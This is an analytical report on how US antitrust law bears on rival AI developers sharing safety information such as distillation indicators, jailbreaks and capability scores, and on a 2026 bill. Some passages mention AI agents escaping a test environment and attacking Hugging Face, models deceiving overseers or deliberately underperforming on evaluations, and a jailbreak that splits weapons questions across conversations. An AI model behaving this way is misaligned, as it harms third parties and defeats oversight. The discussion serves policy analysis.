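| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers got around this restriction through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

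Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same actors. Outsiders can't check these attributions because the records are private. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. This gives readers some reason to be cautious about its wider claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but less reason to doubt the number of exchanges.

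The problem has continued since February. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes a newer method that is harder to block, in which the copier buys other people's conversations with a model. Sharing details of fraudulent accounts would do little to stop this, since the conversations may come from ordinary customers.

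### How rivals could help one another detect it

Anthropic's totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a developer can learn very little from a single account. It has to detect a campaign from the pattern across many accounts, and a copier can make that pattern harder to see by spreading its requests over several developers' models. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told Congress that the evidence needed to counter distillation is scattered across many companies.

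The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed four kinds of information that would help, which Just Security quotes:

- Account indicators. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, for example, so a second developer could look for the same ones.
- Network origins, such as the addresses of a reseller's servers.
- Behavioural patterns, such as many accounts sending similar requests at coordinated times.
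- Hashed prompts. By comparing these short codes, a company can check whether it has received the same prompt without seeing the original.

A simple hash of a prompt changes completely if someone copying a model alters one word, and Anthropic describes variations of a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Sharing behavioural patterns would catch more of these variations, but rivals would also learn more about what the attackers wanted from the model and how the developer detects attacks.

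Some of this sharing already happens. Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the FMF to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while the others declined to comment. So Just Security exaggerates when it writes that US companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation.

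### Identifying distillation and countering it

Meserole described a more specific limit when he testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. In remarks quoted by Just Security, he said FMF members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". Legis1, which covers Congress, summarised him as saying that antitrust had prevented "even basic industry conversations" about countering the practice. That summary is fair, but it omits that members had managed to discuss detection.

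The distinction between identifying and countering a campaign makes legal sense. Companies identify a campaign by exchanging facts about an outsider, but to counter it they might agree to refuse service to a suspected reseller, demand the same proof of identity from new customers, or hold back a model from general release. Jointly refusing service looks like a boycott, and jointly holding back a model could look like an agreement to limit output. The reseller may also have legitimate customers, as Anthropic's example suggests, and they would lose access to all the companies' models at once.

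Other countermeasures seem much safer to discuss. Anthropic is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for ordinary customers. Engineers could compare these techniques without agreeing on whom to serve or what to sell. If members have avoided even that, their lawyers are being more cautious than the boycott problem requires. Meserole's quoted remarks do not show whether the lawyers rejected specific proposals or members never made any.

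The FMF's own rules may also be an obstacle. Its agreement covers risks to public safety and national security, and none of its three published categories mentions distillation by name. Members could treat distillation as a threat because Chinese developers may release copied models without the original safeguards. But distillation also costs members money, and they are not allowed to use the shared information to protect their sales. Google has said that these attacks do not usually endanger ordinary users because they "do not threaten the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services". That statement would make it harder for any developer to claim that the 2015 Act covers distillation.

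### Is antitrust law the obstacle?

Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that antitrust law holds developers back, because he runs the main exchange and described a conversation that had not taken place. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, especially about distillation. He also said he would not lobby for particular policies. But the FMF is supported by industry, and its members would benefit from legal protection. He also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, which would favour his own.

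OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all suggested earlier that antitrust concerns stood in the way of work on security risks, according to Just Security. A company loses nothing by saying so, which means these statements carry less weight than a description of something it gave up. Just Security adds that employees speaking off the record often blame in-house lawyers. That is more useful evidence, but readers can't check it, and the article's writers helped develop the legislation they defend.

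The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbour, companies' risk-averse lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". The FMF agreement, which six companies signed within about a year, doesn't disprove this, because the prediction concerned ordinary employees and the agreement is a formal channel that lawyers helped to design. A researcher who wants to phone a counterpart about something the agreement doesn't clearly cover still has to ask a lawyer first. Just Security notes that the review itself can put busy researchers off asking. Exchanges deterred in this way would leave no record, because nobody proposes them.

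OpenAI took a different view in September 2026. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not believe the three needed an antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

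Lehane had an interest too, because a company already talking to its competitors can hardly say publicly that it needs legal protection to do so. A plaintiff would quote the remark. His statement also covered only the current talks, which were reportedly about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Still, Anthropic had just proposed a limited waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Two companies in the same talks took opposite public positions on whether the law made a waiver necessary, which suggests that willingness to take legal risks matters as well as the law.

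Commercial rivalry is the main alternative explanation. A developer that tells competitors about a dangerous capability also reveals how far ahead it is, and one that shares a good safeguard gives away work it paid for. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, although it calls antitrust fears a central factor. The FMF lists competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalties and legal liability among the fears that discourage sharing. Meserole also asked for guidance on export control law, so antitrust is not the only legal worry.

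Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have had mixed success in catching misuse and have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products. A developer that imposed strict identity checks might lose customers to one that didn't. Developers therefore have a commercial motive for wanting common rules, which gives antitrust lawyers a reason to be suspicious of such rules.

Rivalry explains fairly well why developers are reluctant to share capability results, but not why they would avoid sharing information about distillation, since the American developers all lose customers to the same imitators. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reports an official estimate that distillation costs them billions of dollars a year in profit. If they avoid the subject despite having that much to gain from working together, their lawyers' caution is a more likely reason than rivalry.

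The same money helps explain why the lawyers worry, because imitators sell at lower prices and a joint effort against them by the leading American developers could also protect those developers from cheaper competition. With malware signatures, companies seem mostly to have feared an antitrust risk that barely existed. The risk is partly real for joint action against distillation, so some of the caution is what antitrust law is supposed to produce.

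None of this shows how much sharing antitrust law prevents. The FMF could provide better evidence by publishing how many exchanges its members proposed, how many the lawyers refused or narrowed, and how long the reviews took. It could do so without revealing what members wanted to share. Until then, the most defensible estimate is that antitrust law discourages joint countermeasures and informal contact between researchers more than other kinds of cooperation. Developers would probably keep many capability results to themselves even with a complete exemption.

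## Does the 2014 reasoning hold for AI safety information?

The reasoning behind the 2014 statement holds for the details of fraudulent accounts and for most jailbreaks. It fails for release plans, and it mostly fails for test results from unreleased models. For incident reports, safeguards and training methods, whether it holds depends on how much detail a company shares.

In their 2014 statement, DOJ and the FTC relied on five premises: cyber threat information is technical and narrow; it reveals no prices, output or business plans; it concerns an outside attacker; sharing it makes companies more secure and efficient; and safeguards can keep other information out. An exchange of AI safety information that does not fit one of these premises may still be lawful under the rule of reason. But the 2014 statement was reassuring because the type of information almost settled whether sharing it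 was lawful, and members of such an exchange could no longer argue that.

### Technical, but not always narrow

Most AI safety information is at least as technical as a malware signature. A jailbreak may be a paragraph of odd text, and a dangerous-capability evaluation produces logs that only specialists can interpret.

AI safety information is harder to call narrow. The agencies could describe most cyber threat information by its form: a file hash, an internet address, a string of code. A computer can check that a field in a report contains an address and nothing else, but it has no similar way to check that a field contains only safety information. A developer that wants to explain why its model deceives its overseers may have to describe the data it used, the behaviour it rewarded and the way it tested the result. Those details would be safety information to someone trying to prevent deception,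 but they would also partly reveal how to build the model. Similarly, much of the biology that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to a drug company.

The reply is that the cyber category was looser than the agencies' examples suggest. The agencies included incident reports without defining them, and the power companies' exchange that DOJ cleared in 2000 covered general good practice. An AI exchange could also narrow its subject by listing the forms of information it accepts, such as prompts, payment traces and descriptions of a filter that failed. The premise would then hold for everything on the list. This works well for jailbreaks and account details, but not for training methods, which would still be broad whatever form they were shared in.

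### What a rival learns from a test result

The 2014 reasoning depended mostly on the premise that the shared information reveals no business plans, and that premise is hardest to defend for capability results. Suppose two developers are each preparing a model that writes software. Neither knows how good the other's will be, so both spend heavily and hurry. One then warns the other, for safety reasons, that its unreleased model broke into 70 per cent of the networks in a test. Breaking into networks and writing good software require many of the same skills, so the rival can now make a fair guess at how well the new product will sell.

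If the rival is behind, it may work harder, which is good for customers. If it is ahead, it might delay its own launch, spend less on research, or keep its prices up for longer. The effect of a single warning could go either way. A standing exchange is more worrying because each developer would keep learning how much pressure it was under, and companies compete partly because they are uncertain about their rivals. Under the agencies' test, slower improvement would count as harm, just as higher prices would.

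Felstead describes a related danger, that developers working together on safety might come to focus on different sectors or abilities, with an unspoken understanding that they won't compete in each other's areas. Shared capability results would make that easier, since each developer could see where it was strongest. He also notes that a developer with access to a rival's non-public model may be able to infer market-sensitive facts from it, even if nobody mentions a price or a date.

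In his later article, Felstead suggests that this kind of worry may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. Another, simpler explanation is that few companies would want a competitor to examine their next product.

Supporters of sharing can reply that developers already publish much of this information. Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a document that reports the model's results on safety tests, often including tests related to weapons and hacking. Rivals can also buy access to the model and test it themselves. A shared score for a released model therefore gives them little information they couldn't get on their own, unless the developer ran the test with the safeguards switched off, since customers can't switch them off.

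This reply works for released models but not for unreleased ones, where a private warning would often be most useful. Publishing a score in a system card also lets customers compare products, which makes developers compete harder. Sharing the score only among sellers doesn't have this effect, because customers never see it.

AI developers would be telling rival makers about flaws in their own products, whereas the power companies mostly shared flaws in equipment they had bought. Under the plan the Department of Justice described, the power companies' reports also went to the maker of the faulty product, so that customers and suppliers could repair it together. These differences weaken another argument supporters can make, that the agencies were not troubled by the sharing of cyber vulnerabilities even though these reveal product weaknesses.

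Even so, the comparison holds for jailbreaks. A company that admits a flaw may be embarrassed, and its rivals may use the flaw in their sales pitches, but this is ordinary competition. Antitrust law is concerned with information that helps rivals predict one another's prices, output and products. A flaw in a chatbot already on sale is little help in predicting these. A high score for an unreleased model raises more concern because it gives rivals a fairly good idea of the company's next product.

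### When the hazard is the developer's own model

The third premise, that the information concerns an outside attacker, supports the second only when the threat comes from outside the company. If the hazard is the company's own model, the company can't describe the hazard without describing its product.

In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model. Other developers had good reason to ask which model was involved, because an accident with an old model would have different lessons. But the answer also reveals that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to do this.

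The strongest argument that the 2014 reasoning holds is that a victim needs the same information whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. Hugging Face needed to know which weakness the agents used and what traces they left, and a report limited to those facts would closely resemble one about a human intruder. The agencies' definition of a threat also did not require the threat to come from an outsider.

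So the premise is best understood as a shortcut for asking whether the company can describe the danger without describing its product. If an agent breaks into a network, the company can describe the method of entry this way, but the cause much less well. It can hardly separate a score on a weapons evaluation from the product at all, because the danger is what the product can do.

### Distillers are also competitors

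The premise seems to hold for adversarial distillation, because the attacker is an outsider. But the outsider may also sell a cheaper competing product, so a joint defence can shield the developers from competition as well as fraud.

The developers have a strong case for sharing evidence of fraud. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names has no right to them, and a developer that cannot stop others from copying its research has less reason to pay for it. Blocking the accounts stops one method of building a rival model, but the company can still train one in other ways.

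The case for applying the 2014 reasoning weakens as the definition of distillation expands. Suppose a startup pays for its account under its own name but breaks the developer's rule against training a competing model. If every large developer learns of the breach and closes the startup's accounts, they will have jointly enforced a ban on competing with them. The startup may have broken a contract with one of them, but it has not attacked anyone's computer. An exchange could reduce this danger by accepting only evidence of deception, such as false identities or stolen payment cards, and rejecting reports that a customer seems to be building a rival product.

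DOJ has not indicated which exchanges of AI safety information it would challenge. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its Antitrust Division, declined to comment specifically on the joint effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against copying. He called it "certainly something that we monitor" and said he was open to new approaches, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Neither remark gives a company's lawyers much guidance, but Assefi did not treat the effort as a "no-brainer", as his predecessor had treated the sharing of malware signatures.

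### Safeguards and training methods as trade advantages

A safeguard can also help a developer win customers. A bank choosing a chatbot for its staff may well pay more for one that resists hidden instructions in emails. A training method that makes a model easier to control may also make it better at following ordinary instructions. Developers could share these techniques without revealing prices or launch dates, but the techniques would still be something rivals would pay for.

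Sharing a safety technique usually makes the recipients stronger competitors, which is the opposite of what a cartel wants. Felstead argues that developers could take a joint approach to safety and still compete on their other strengths. He seems to be right in the case of a developer that voluntarily gives away a good filter.

The risk comes from members' obligations to one another. If each must share every new safeguard, none gains an advantage by inventing a better one, and all may spend less on the work. If members also agree to use the same filter and stop looking for alternatives, an attacker who defeats it can defeat them all, and customers who want something better have no other option. An exchange can avoid most of this by letting members choose which techniques to share and which to use, much as the power companies' exchange did.

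### Which safety benefits count

In 2014 the agencies could count better security as a competitive benefit because it makes companies' services more reliable and cheaper to run. AI developers would like to count a larger benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that difficult.

The society had about 69,000 members, including some 12,000 consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to give a prospective client any price the client could compare with another engineer's. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee.

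The trial court made no finding on whether competitive bidding endangered the public, as the society claimed, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court didn't have to make one. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public in a particular industry. Companies that think competition is bad in their industry would have to ask Congress for an exemption. The Court noted that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if made badly, and said that exempting potentially dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

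Safety is still relevant to antitrust analysis. The Court assumed that competition improves safety along with quality and durability, so companies can promote competition by helping one another make safer products. It also noted in a footnote that courts had upheld some marketing restraints related to product safety, provided the restraints had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or protecting itself from liability.

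The opinion offers a practical way to distinguish acceptable safety arguments from barred ones. The Court pointed out that the engineers' rule could serve its purpose only if it kept prices up. One can similarly ask whether an AI exchange makes the public safer because the companies know more or because they compete less.

A developer that receives a jailbreak pattern and repairs its filter competes as hard as before and gives its customers a better product, so the benefit counts. The money developers save by sharing a test that each would otherwise have to design also counts. If they all agree to launch later, any extra safety comes from competing less and does not count under the Court's reasoning. Holland & Knight expects courts to see a large difference between companies that agree to slow down together and companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

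The distinction also affects how developers should defend an exchange. Felstead begins his case for collaboration with the danger of a "race to the bottom", in which commercial pressure leads developers to neglect safety. He may well be right about the pressure, but as an antitrust defence this closely resembles the engineers' argument about bidding. The same exchange could fare better in court if developers defend it as a way to build better filters rather than as a way to relieve commercial pressure.

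Benefits to people who are not customers are the hardest to count. Most users never ask a chatbot about nerve agents and would not pay more for one that refuses to discuss them. The refusal benefits possible victims, who may never have used the product. A developer could answer that business customers prefer a supplier that avoids disasters, that fewer disasters mean less liability, and that shared testing is cheaper. A court could probably count all of these benefits. But they are much smaller than the one that made the developer want to share, so they might not outweigh a serious loss of competition.

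This problem arises only when an exchange threatens to harm competition. If a court sees no such harm in sharing jailbreak patterns, it doesn't have to weigh the benefit of preventing attacks. A court is more likely to see harm in sharing capability results, and it may be unable to count the main benefit of doing so.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether courts applying the rule of reason to the professions could ever consider benefits other than increased competition. AI developers can't rely much on that view, because five justices joined the stricter reasoning and AI companies are not members of a learned profession.

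### Can an exchange keep sensitive facts out?

The last premise is that rules can separate threat information from everything else. This has worked, at least on paper, when firms could share the useful facts without the sensitive ones. For example, DOJ approved a plan for securities firms to share information about the Year 2000 problem through their trade association. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Antitrust Division Approves Securities Industry Y2K Plan* explains that enforcers worried about "spill-over", meaning that competitors who meet to discuss a permitted subject may start discussing prices. DOJ therefore barred the firms from sharing price information, which they didn't need to fix how their computers handled dates.

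An AI exchange can treat launch dates and prices in the same way, but not capability results, because the sensitive fact is also the warning. The exchange would have to make those results less precise, share them later, or show them to fewer people.

Aggregation is a common way to make figures less sensitive, but it works poorly in a small group. If three developers pool their scores and the average is 50 per cent, a developer that scored 30 knows that the other two averaged 60. In a group of two, each developer can work out the other's exact score. An average also hides the alarming result that the members most need to see.

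A more promising option is for a neutral body to receive the scores and pass on only a warning, provided it actually withholds the scores. DOJ argued in its 2026 filing about frozen potatoes that companies can act jointly through an intermediary, so merely sending the scores through the FMF would change little.

Another option is for each company to restrict who sees the information internally. Safety engineers could read a rival's results on condition that they take no part in product decisions. This is realistic at a large developer, but at a small one the person who reads the results may also decide when to launch.

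All these rules matter more because there are so few frontier developers. These developers sell similar products to the same customers, whereas cyber threat information often passes between industries, such as from a bank to a hospital. But ISACs also connect direct competitors, and DOJ's cybersecurity letters did not depend on the members being distant rivals. Capability scores are easier for a cartel to use when there are only a few rivals to watch, whereas hostile internet addresses are useless to a cartel of any size.

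The withdrawn 2000 guidelines reflected this concern. They presumed some collaborations lawful if the partners together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. They also presumed research collaborations lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for the partners' own. Felstead thinks neither rule would have helped frontier developers much.

Some of the developers also own stakes in others. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the opinion newsletter AI Central, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent and notes that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. All four companies belong to the FMF. A company that owns part of a rival already has some reason to compete with it less fiercely, so an enforcer would look more closely at the information the two exchange.

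### One incident in three versions

In a hypothetical incident, a group opens 40 accounts with the same few prepaid cards. It gets past a chatbot's safeguards by spreading its questions about a biological weapon over many conversations, so that each looks like homework. The developer notices and closes the accounts. Its engineers find that the same method works on the company's next model, so managers postpone the launch for six weeks while the team repairs the filter. The security team wants to warn five rivals.

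#### The jailbreak pattern and account indicators

In the first version, the report describes how the group divided up its questions and lists the card details, internet addresses and times of use. All five premises hold. The information is technical, fits a standard form, and concerns an outside group. Rivals can use it to search their own records and improve their filters. They learn that the sender's safeguard failed, which may embarrass the sender, but nothing about its prices or next product.

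The antitrust clause of the 2015 Act may not protect a report of a request for help with a biological weapon, because such a request does not clearly threaten a computer. But the reasoning of the 2014 statement does not depend on whether the request concerns a computer virus or a biological one, because the subject does not affect how easily rivals could use the report to weaken competition.

The developer should still remove any innocent customers who shared an internet address with the group, and let each rival decide for itself whether to close matching accounts.

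#### Adding the unreleased model's score

The second version adds one sentence reporting that, with this jailbreak, the current model scored 31 per cent on the company's biological-weapons evaluation and the next model scored 62 per cent. The developer has a serious reason to include it, because rivals may be preparing models of similar strength and will treat the jailbreak as more urgent if they know how much it could reveal.

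They also learn from the sentence that a new model exists and has far more knowledge of biology than the old one. A competitor that sells to drug companies would find that very useful, so the premise that the report reveals no business plans fails. The premise about an outside attacker also fails, because the added danger comes from the product itself. The report is still technical but no longer narrow. The benefit is real, but much of it goes to possible victims, whom a court may not count as part of the market. The exchange can't delete the number without losing some of the warning.

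The developer has several ways to keep most of the warning:

- Redaction. It could replace both scores with a statement that the jailbreak can produce seriously dangerous answers from at least one capable model. Rivals would know that the matter is urgent but not how good the next product is.
- Sharing the test. It could send rivals the evaluation itself, so that they can run it on their own models. This is probably the best solution, because a rival's own score tells it more about its own danger than the sender's score does. The questions would need strict security.
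- Delay. It could share the scores when it releases the model and publishes them in the system card. That restores the premise about business plans completely, but the warning arrives late.
- Aggregation. It could ask the exchange to publish an average for all the members, but six companies are too few to hide a jump from 31 to 62, and an average gives nobody a reason to act tonight.

If redaction removes the evidence from warnings marked "serious", a security team that often receives them will begin to ignore them. A neutral tester could see the scores and confirm that the label is justified. An urgent warning from a known sender would still suggest that the sender has a strong model. Anonymous reports would help a little, but with so few members, the others could often guess who sent them.

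#### Adding the six-week delay

The third version also includes the news that the launch will slip by six weeks. This detail fails almost every test. A launch date is neither technical nor about an attacker, and it is information about future output. It doesn't improve the recipients' security, because they can block the jailbreak just as well without it.

One argument for including it is that rivals might feel able to take time over their own repairs if they knew a competitor wouldn't overtake them in the meantime. But that benefit comes from weaker competition, which is the argument the Supreme Court rejected.

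The team can fix this by deleting the sentence, which is the worst item in the report and the easiest to remove, since the warning doesn't need it. If the team wants to tell others how long such a repair takes, it can do so after the launch, when the date is in the past. The developer can still decide on its own to delay. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court accepted that a single seller might independently refuse to discuss a price until it understood the job, and that this decision could not be challenged under antitrust law.

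### Developers left outside the exchange

The harm discussed so far is that members might compete less with one another. An exchange can also harm competition by weakening companies outside it. If a startup doesn't receive the warnings that six large developers exchange, business customers may reasonably decide to buy from a member instead.

A small exchange has a reasonable defence for excluding a startup. Its members have not made the startup's product worse, and companies do not normally have to help their competitors. If they had to share everything with everyone, they might share nothing. The defence is weaker when the members are most of the leading companies and a developer cannot sell a safe product without their warnings. Excluding a rival then looks more like a joint refusal to supply it.

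The exchanges in the cybersecurity letters largely avoided the problem of excluding competitors by keeping membership open. The power companies' institute assured the Department of Justice that its exchange would not disadvantage any firm or segment of the energy markets. AI developers would find such a promise harder to keep. A detailed jailbreak is dangerous if it reaches people who would misuse it, and an exchange open to every developer would have to admit companies that some members accuse of copying their models. An exchange could justify excluding some applicants based on how carefully they protect information, but a test of size or spending on computing would be much harder to justify because it would mostly exclude smaller competitors.

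An exchange could also vary access by type of information, sending jailbreak patterns to any developer that can store them safely but limiting the most dangerous test materials to those with a specific need. Wider access is usually better for safety as well, because attackers blocked by members will try the same method on nonmembers. The premise that sharing makes companies more secure therefore holds best when the exchange leaves no exposed group outside.

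Shared standards create a stronger form of exclusion. AI Central argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. Suppose the members agree that no responsible developer should release a model without a test that costs several million dollars. A startup may be unable to afford a test that the members can easily pay for. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel similarly warned of industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Sharing a test carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on the score that every competitor must achieve.

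Access to a model can raise the same concern. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central reports that the members share sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to a preview of the model. It also reports that an April analysis on the website ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. The argument is untested, and a company may normally choose its own customers. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic's direct competitors had a say in who could join.

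FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned in September 2026 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", Mondaq reports, meaning that established companies would use both to keep challengers out. He was responding to broader proposals than an exchange of jailbreaks. Mondaq advises companies planning any safety collaboration to assess whether it could exclude competitors, which the 2014 statement did not discuss. It had little need to for malware signatures, because an outsider could usually buy similar protection from a security company. An AI startup may have nowhere to buy warnings about its rivals' unpublished jailbreaks.

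### The premises applied to each kind of information

In the table, "partly" means the answer depends on the detail shared. The last column shows whether an exchange could remove the sensitive part and still pass on a useful warning.

| Information | 1. Technical and narrow | 2. No prices, output or plans | 3. Outside attacker | 4. Security or efficiency gain | 5. Rules can keep the rest out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
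| Attacker and account indicators | Holds | Holds | Holds, but a distiller may also be a competitor | Holds | Holds |
| Jailbreaks | Holds | Holds if the report omits what unreleased models can do | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Safeguards | Partly | Partly; may reveal a selling point | Partly; describes the developer's own defence | Holds if members remain free to choose | Partly |
| Capability results, released model | Partly | Mostly holds; often public already | Fails | Partly; many who benefit are not customers | Holds |
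| Capability results, unreleased model | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly; many who benefit are not customers | Partly; share the test or a severity warning |
| Incident reports | Partly | Partly | Depends on the incident | Holds | Mostly holds; the cause is harder to separate than the method |
| Training methods | Fails | Partly; may reveal how the next model will improve | Fails | Partly | Partly |
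| Release plans | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds; leave them out |

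## How does the 2026 bill change the 2015 clause for AI?

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the 2026 bill) would let rival developers exchange test results from unreleased models, which the 2015 clause mostly does not cover. It would also let them agree to delay a model's release, which neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 Act protects. In return, a company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026.

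### The six risks

Companies get protection only for dealing with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six, which can arise at any stage from training to release:

- Foreign theft or use. A "covered nation", or an organisation it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. Just Security gives the four covered nations as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
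- Weapons. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- Critical infrastructure. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or on national public health or safety.
- Loss of control. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to oversee, test, restrict or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
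- Self-improvement. AI autonomously improves AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- Unauthorised access. AI is vulnerable to access that creates a substantial risk of any of the other harms, or that a covered nation directs or benefits from.

The list fills the largest gaps in the 2015 clause. A high score on a biological-weapons evaluation would clearly relate to a covered risk, and so would a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. Evidence that a model deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities would probably qualify too, because doing so reduces its developer's ability to evaluate it. A cybersecurity threat under the 2015 Act is an action, but a covered risk is only a potential, so information can qualify even if nobody has attacked anything.

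The bill does not define "offensive cyber weapon", and a model uses the same skill to find flaws for attackers and defenders. A developer could therefore argue that almost any leading model substantially helps with such weapons. But the bill's list omits many harms that worry the public. Developers that wanted to share information about chatbots that encourage self-harm, or about models that help with ordinary fraud, would still depend on general antitrust law.

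### What companies could share

Any two or more "non-Federal entities" could use the protection. The bill takes this term from the 2015 Act, where it covers companies, non-profits and individuals as well as state and local governments. A startup or a university laboratory would have the same protection as a member of the FMF. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors' press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mentions sharing through particular bodies, including the FMF and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill names no such body, so companies could also deal with one another directly.

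Under the 2026 bill, AI developers could exchange any information "relating to" a covered risk. This is much broader than the 2015 Act's requirement that an indicator be "necessary" to describe a threat. For example, a developer could easily show that a complete set of hacking scores relates to the risk of cyber weapons.

The bill also defines "assistance" to include software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources, with no limit on the amount. A developer could therefore lend a rival its monitoring software or the computing time to repeat a safety test. But a very large gift of computing power would help the rival build better products as well as safer ones, and the companies would then struggle to prove that security was their only purpose.

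### Agreements to delay or limit a model

The bill's second protection would cover agreements to delay or "otherwise limit" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, provided the companies' exclusive purpose was to reduce covered risks. Before starting, the companies would have to send the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

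This changes antitrust law much more than the protection for sharing does. An agreement to limit output is ordinarily illegal per se, and *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to defend one on safety grounds without an exemption from Congress.

Developers would notify DOJ but would not need its permission. The bill contains no waiting period, no deadline for DOJ to respond and no maximum length for a delay. Two developers could send their notice in the morning and stop a launch that afternoon, whereas a business review letter usually takes months. That speed would be valuable in an emergency, but DOJ might learn of a restriction only hours before it affected customers.

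The words "otherwise limit" and "use" could cover much more than release dates. Suppose several developers agreed to stop serving a reseller that they suspected of supplying accounts to a foreign laboratory. They could describe this as an agreement to limit the use of their models, and notify DOJ. That might let the FMF's members discuss countermeasures against distillation, which they have so far avoided doing. However, a court could decide that Congress meant limits on a model, not on a particular customer.

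### The 2015 clause and the 2026 bill compared

| Point | 2015 clause | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Form of protection | Exemption | Exemption that works as an affirmative defence |
| Burden of proof | Clause does not assign it | On the company, which must show that its account is more likely true than not |
| Required purpose | Cybersecurity purpose | Good faith, and a security purpose with at most an "insubstantial" part for anything else |
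| Conduct outside the protection | Price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive planning | For sharing, the same list without customer lists or future competitive planning; for delays, no list |
| Limits on the recipient | The information or assistance must help with a cybersecurity threat | The recipient must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls |
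| Agreements to delay products | Not covered | Covered |
| Notice to DOJ | None | Before a delay or limit, but not before sharing |
| Injunctions | No special rule | The Attorney General can stop conduct if the defence fails or if it would probably increase overall risk |
| Material given to government | The Act exempts shared threat data from public-records requests | DOJ must keep notices from the public and use them only for injunctions |
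| Expiry | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

Several of these changes exist because AI safety information has commercial value. The 2015 clause mainly limits the type of information it covers, so it excludes most capability scores. The 2026 bill covers these scores but regulates why companies share them and what recipients do with them. A recipient that passed the scores to its product managers would lose its own protection, but the sender would apparently keep its protection if it had shared them in good faith.

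This approach is harder to apply in practice, because a lawyer can check whether an email contains a launch date by reading it, but can judge its purpose only by asking the senders and looking through their other messages. Disputes over purpose also take the longest to resolve in court. The 2015 Act requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over properly shared indicators, but the 2026 bill has no such provision and offers no protection against privacy or contract claims. A developer whose model weights had been stolen would therefore do better to rely on the 2015 Act while it lasts, and use the new defence only for information that the older clause doesn't cover.

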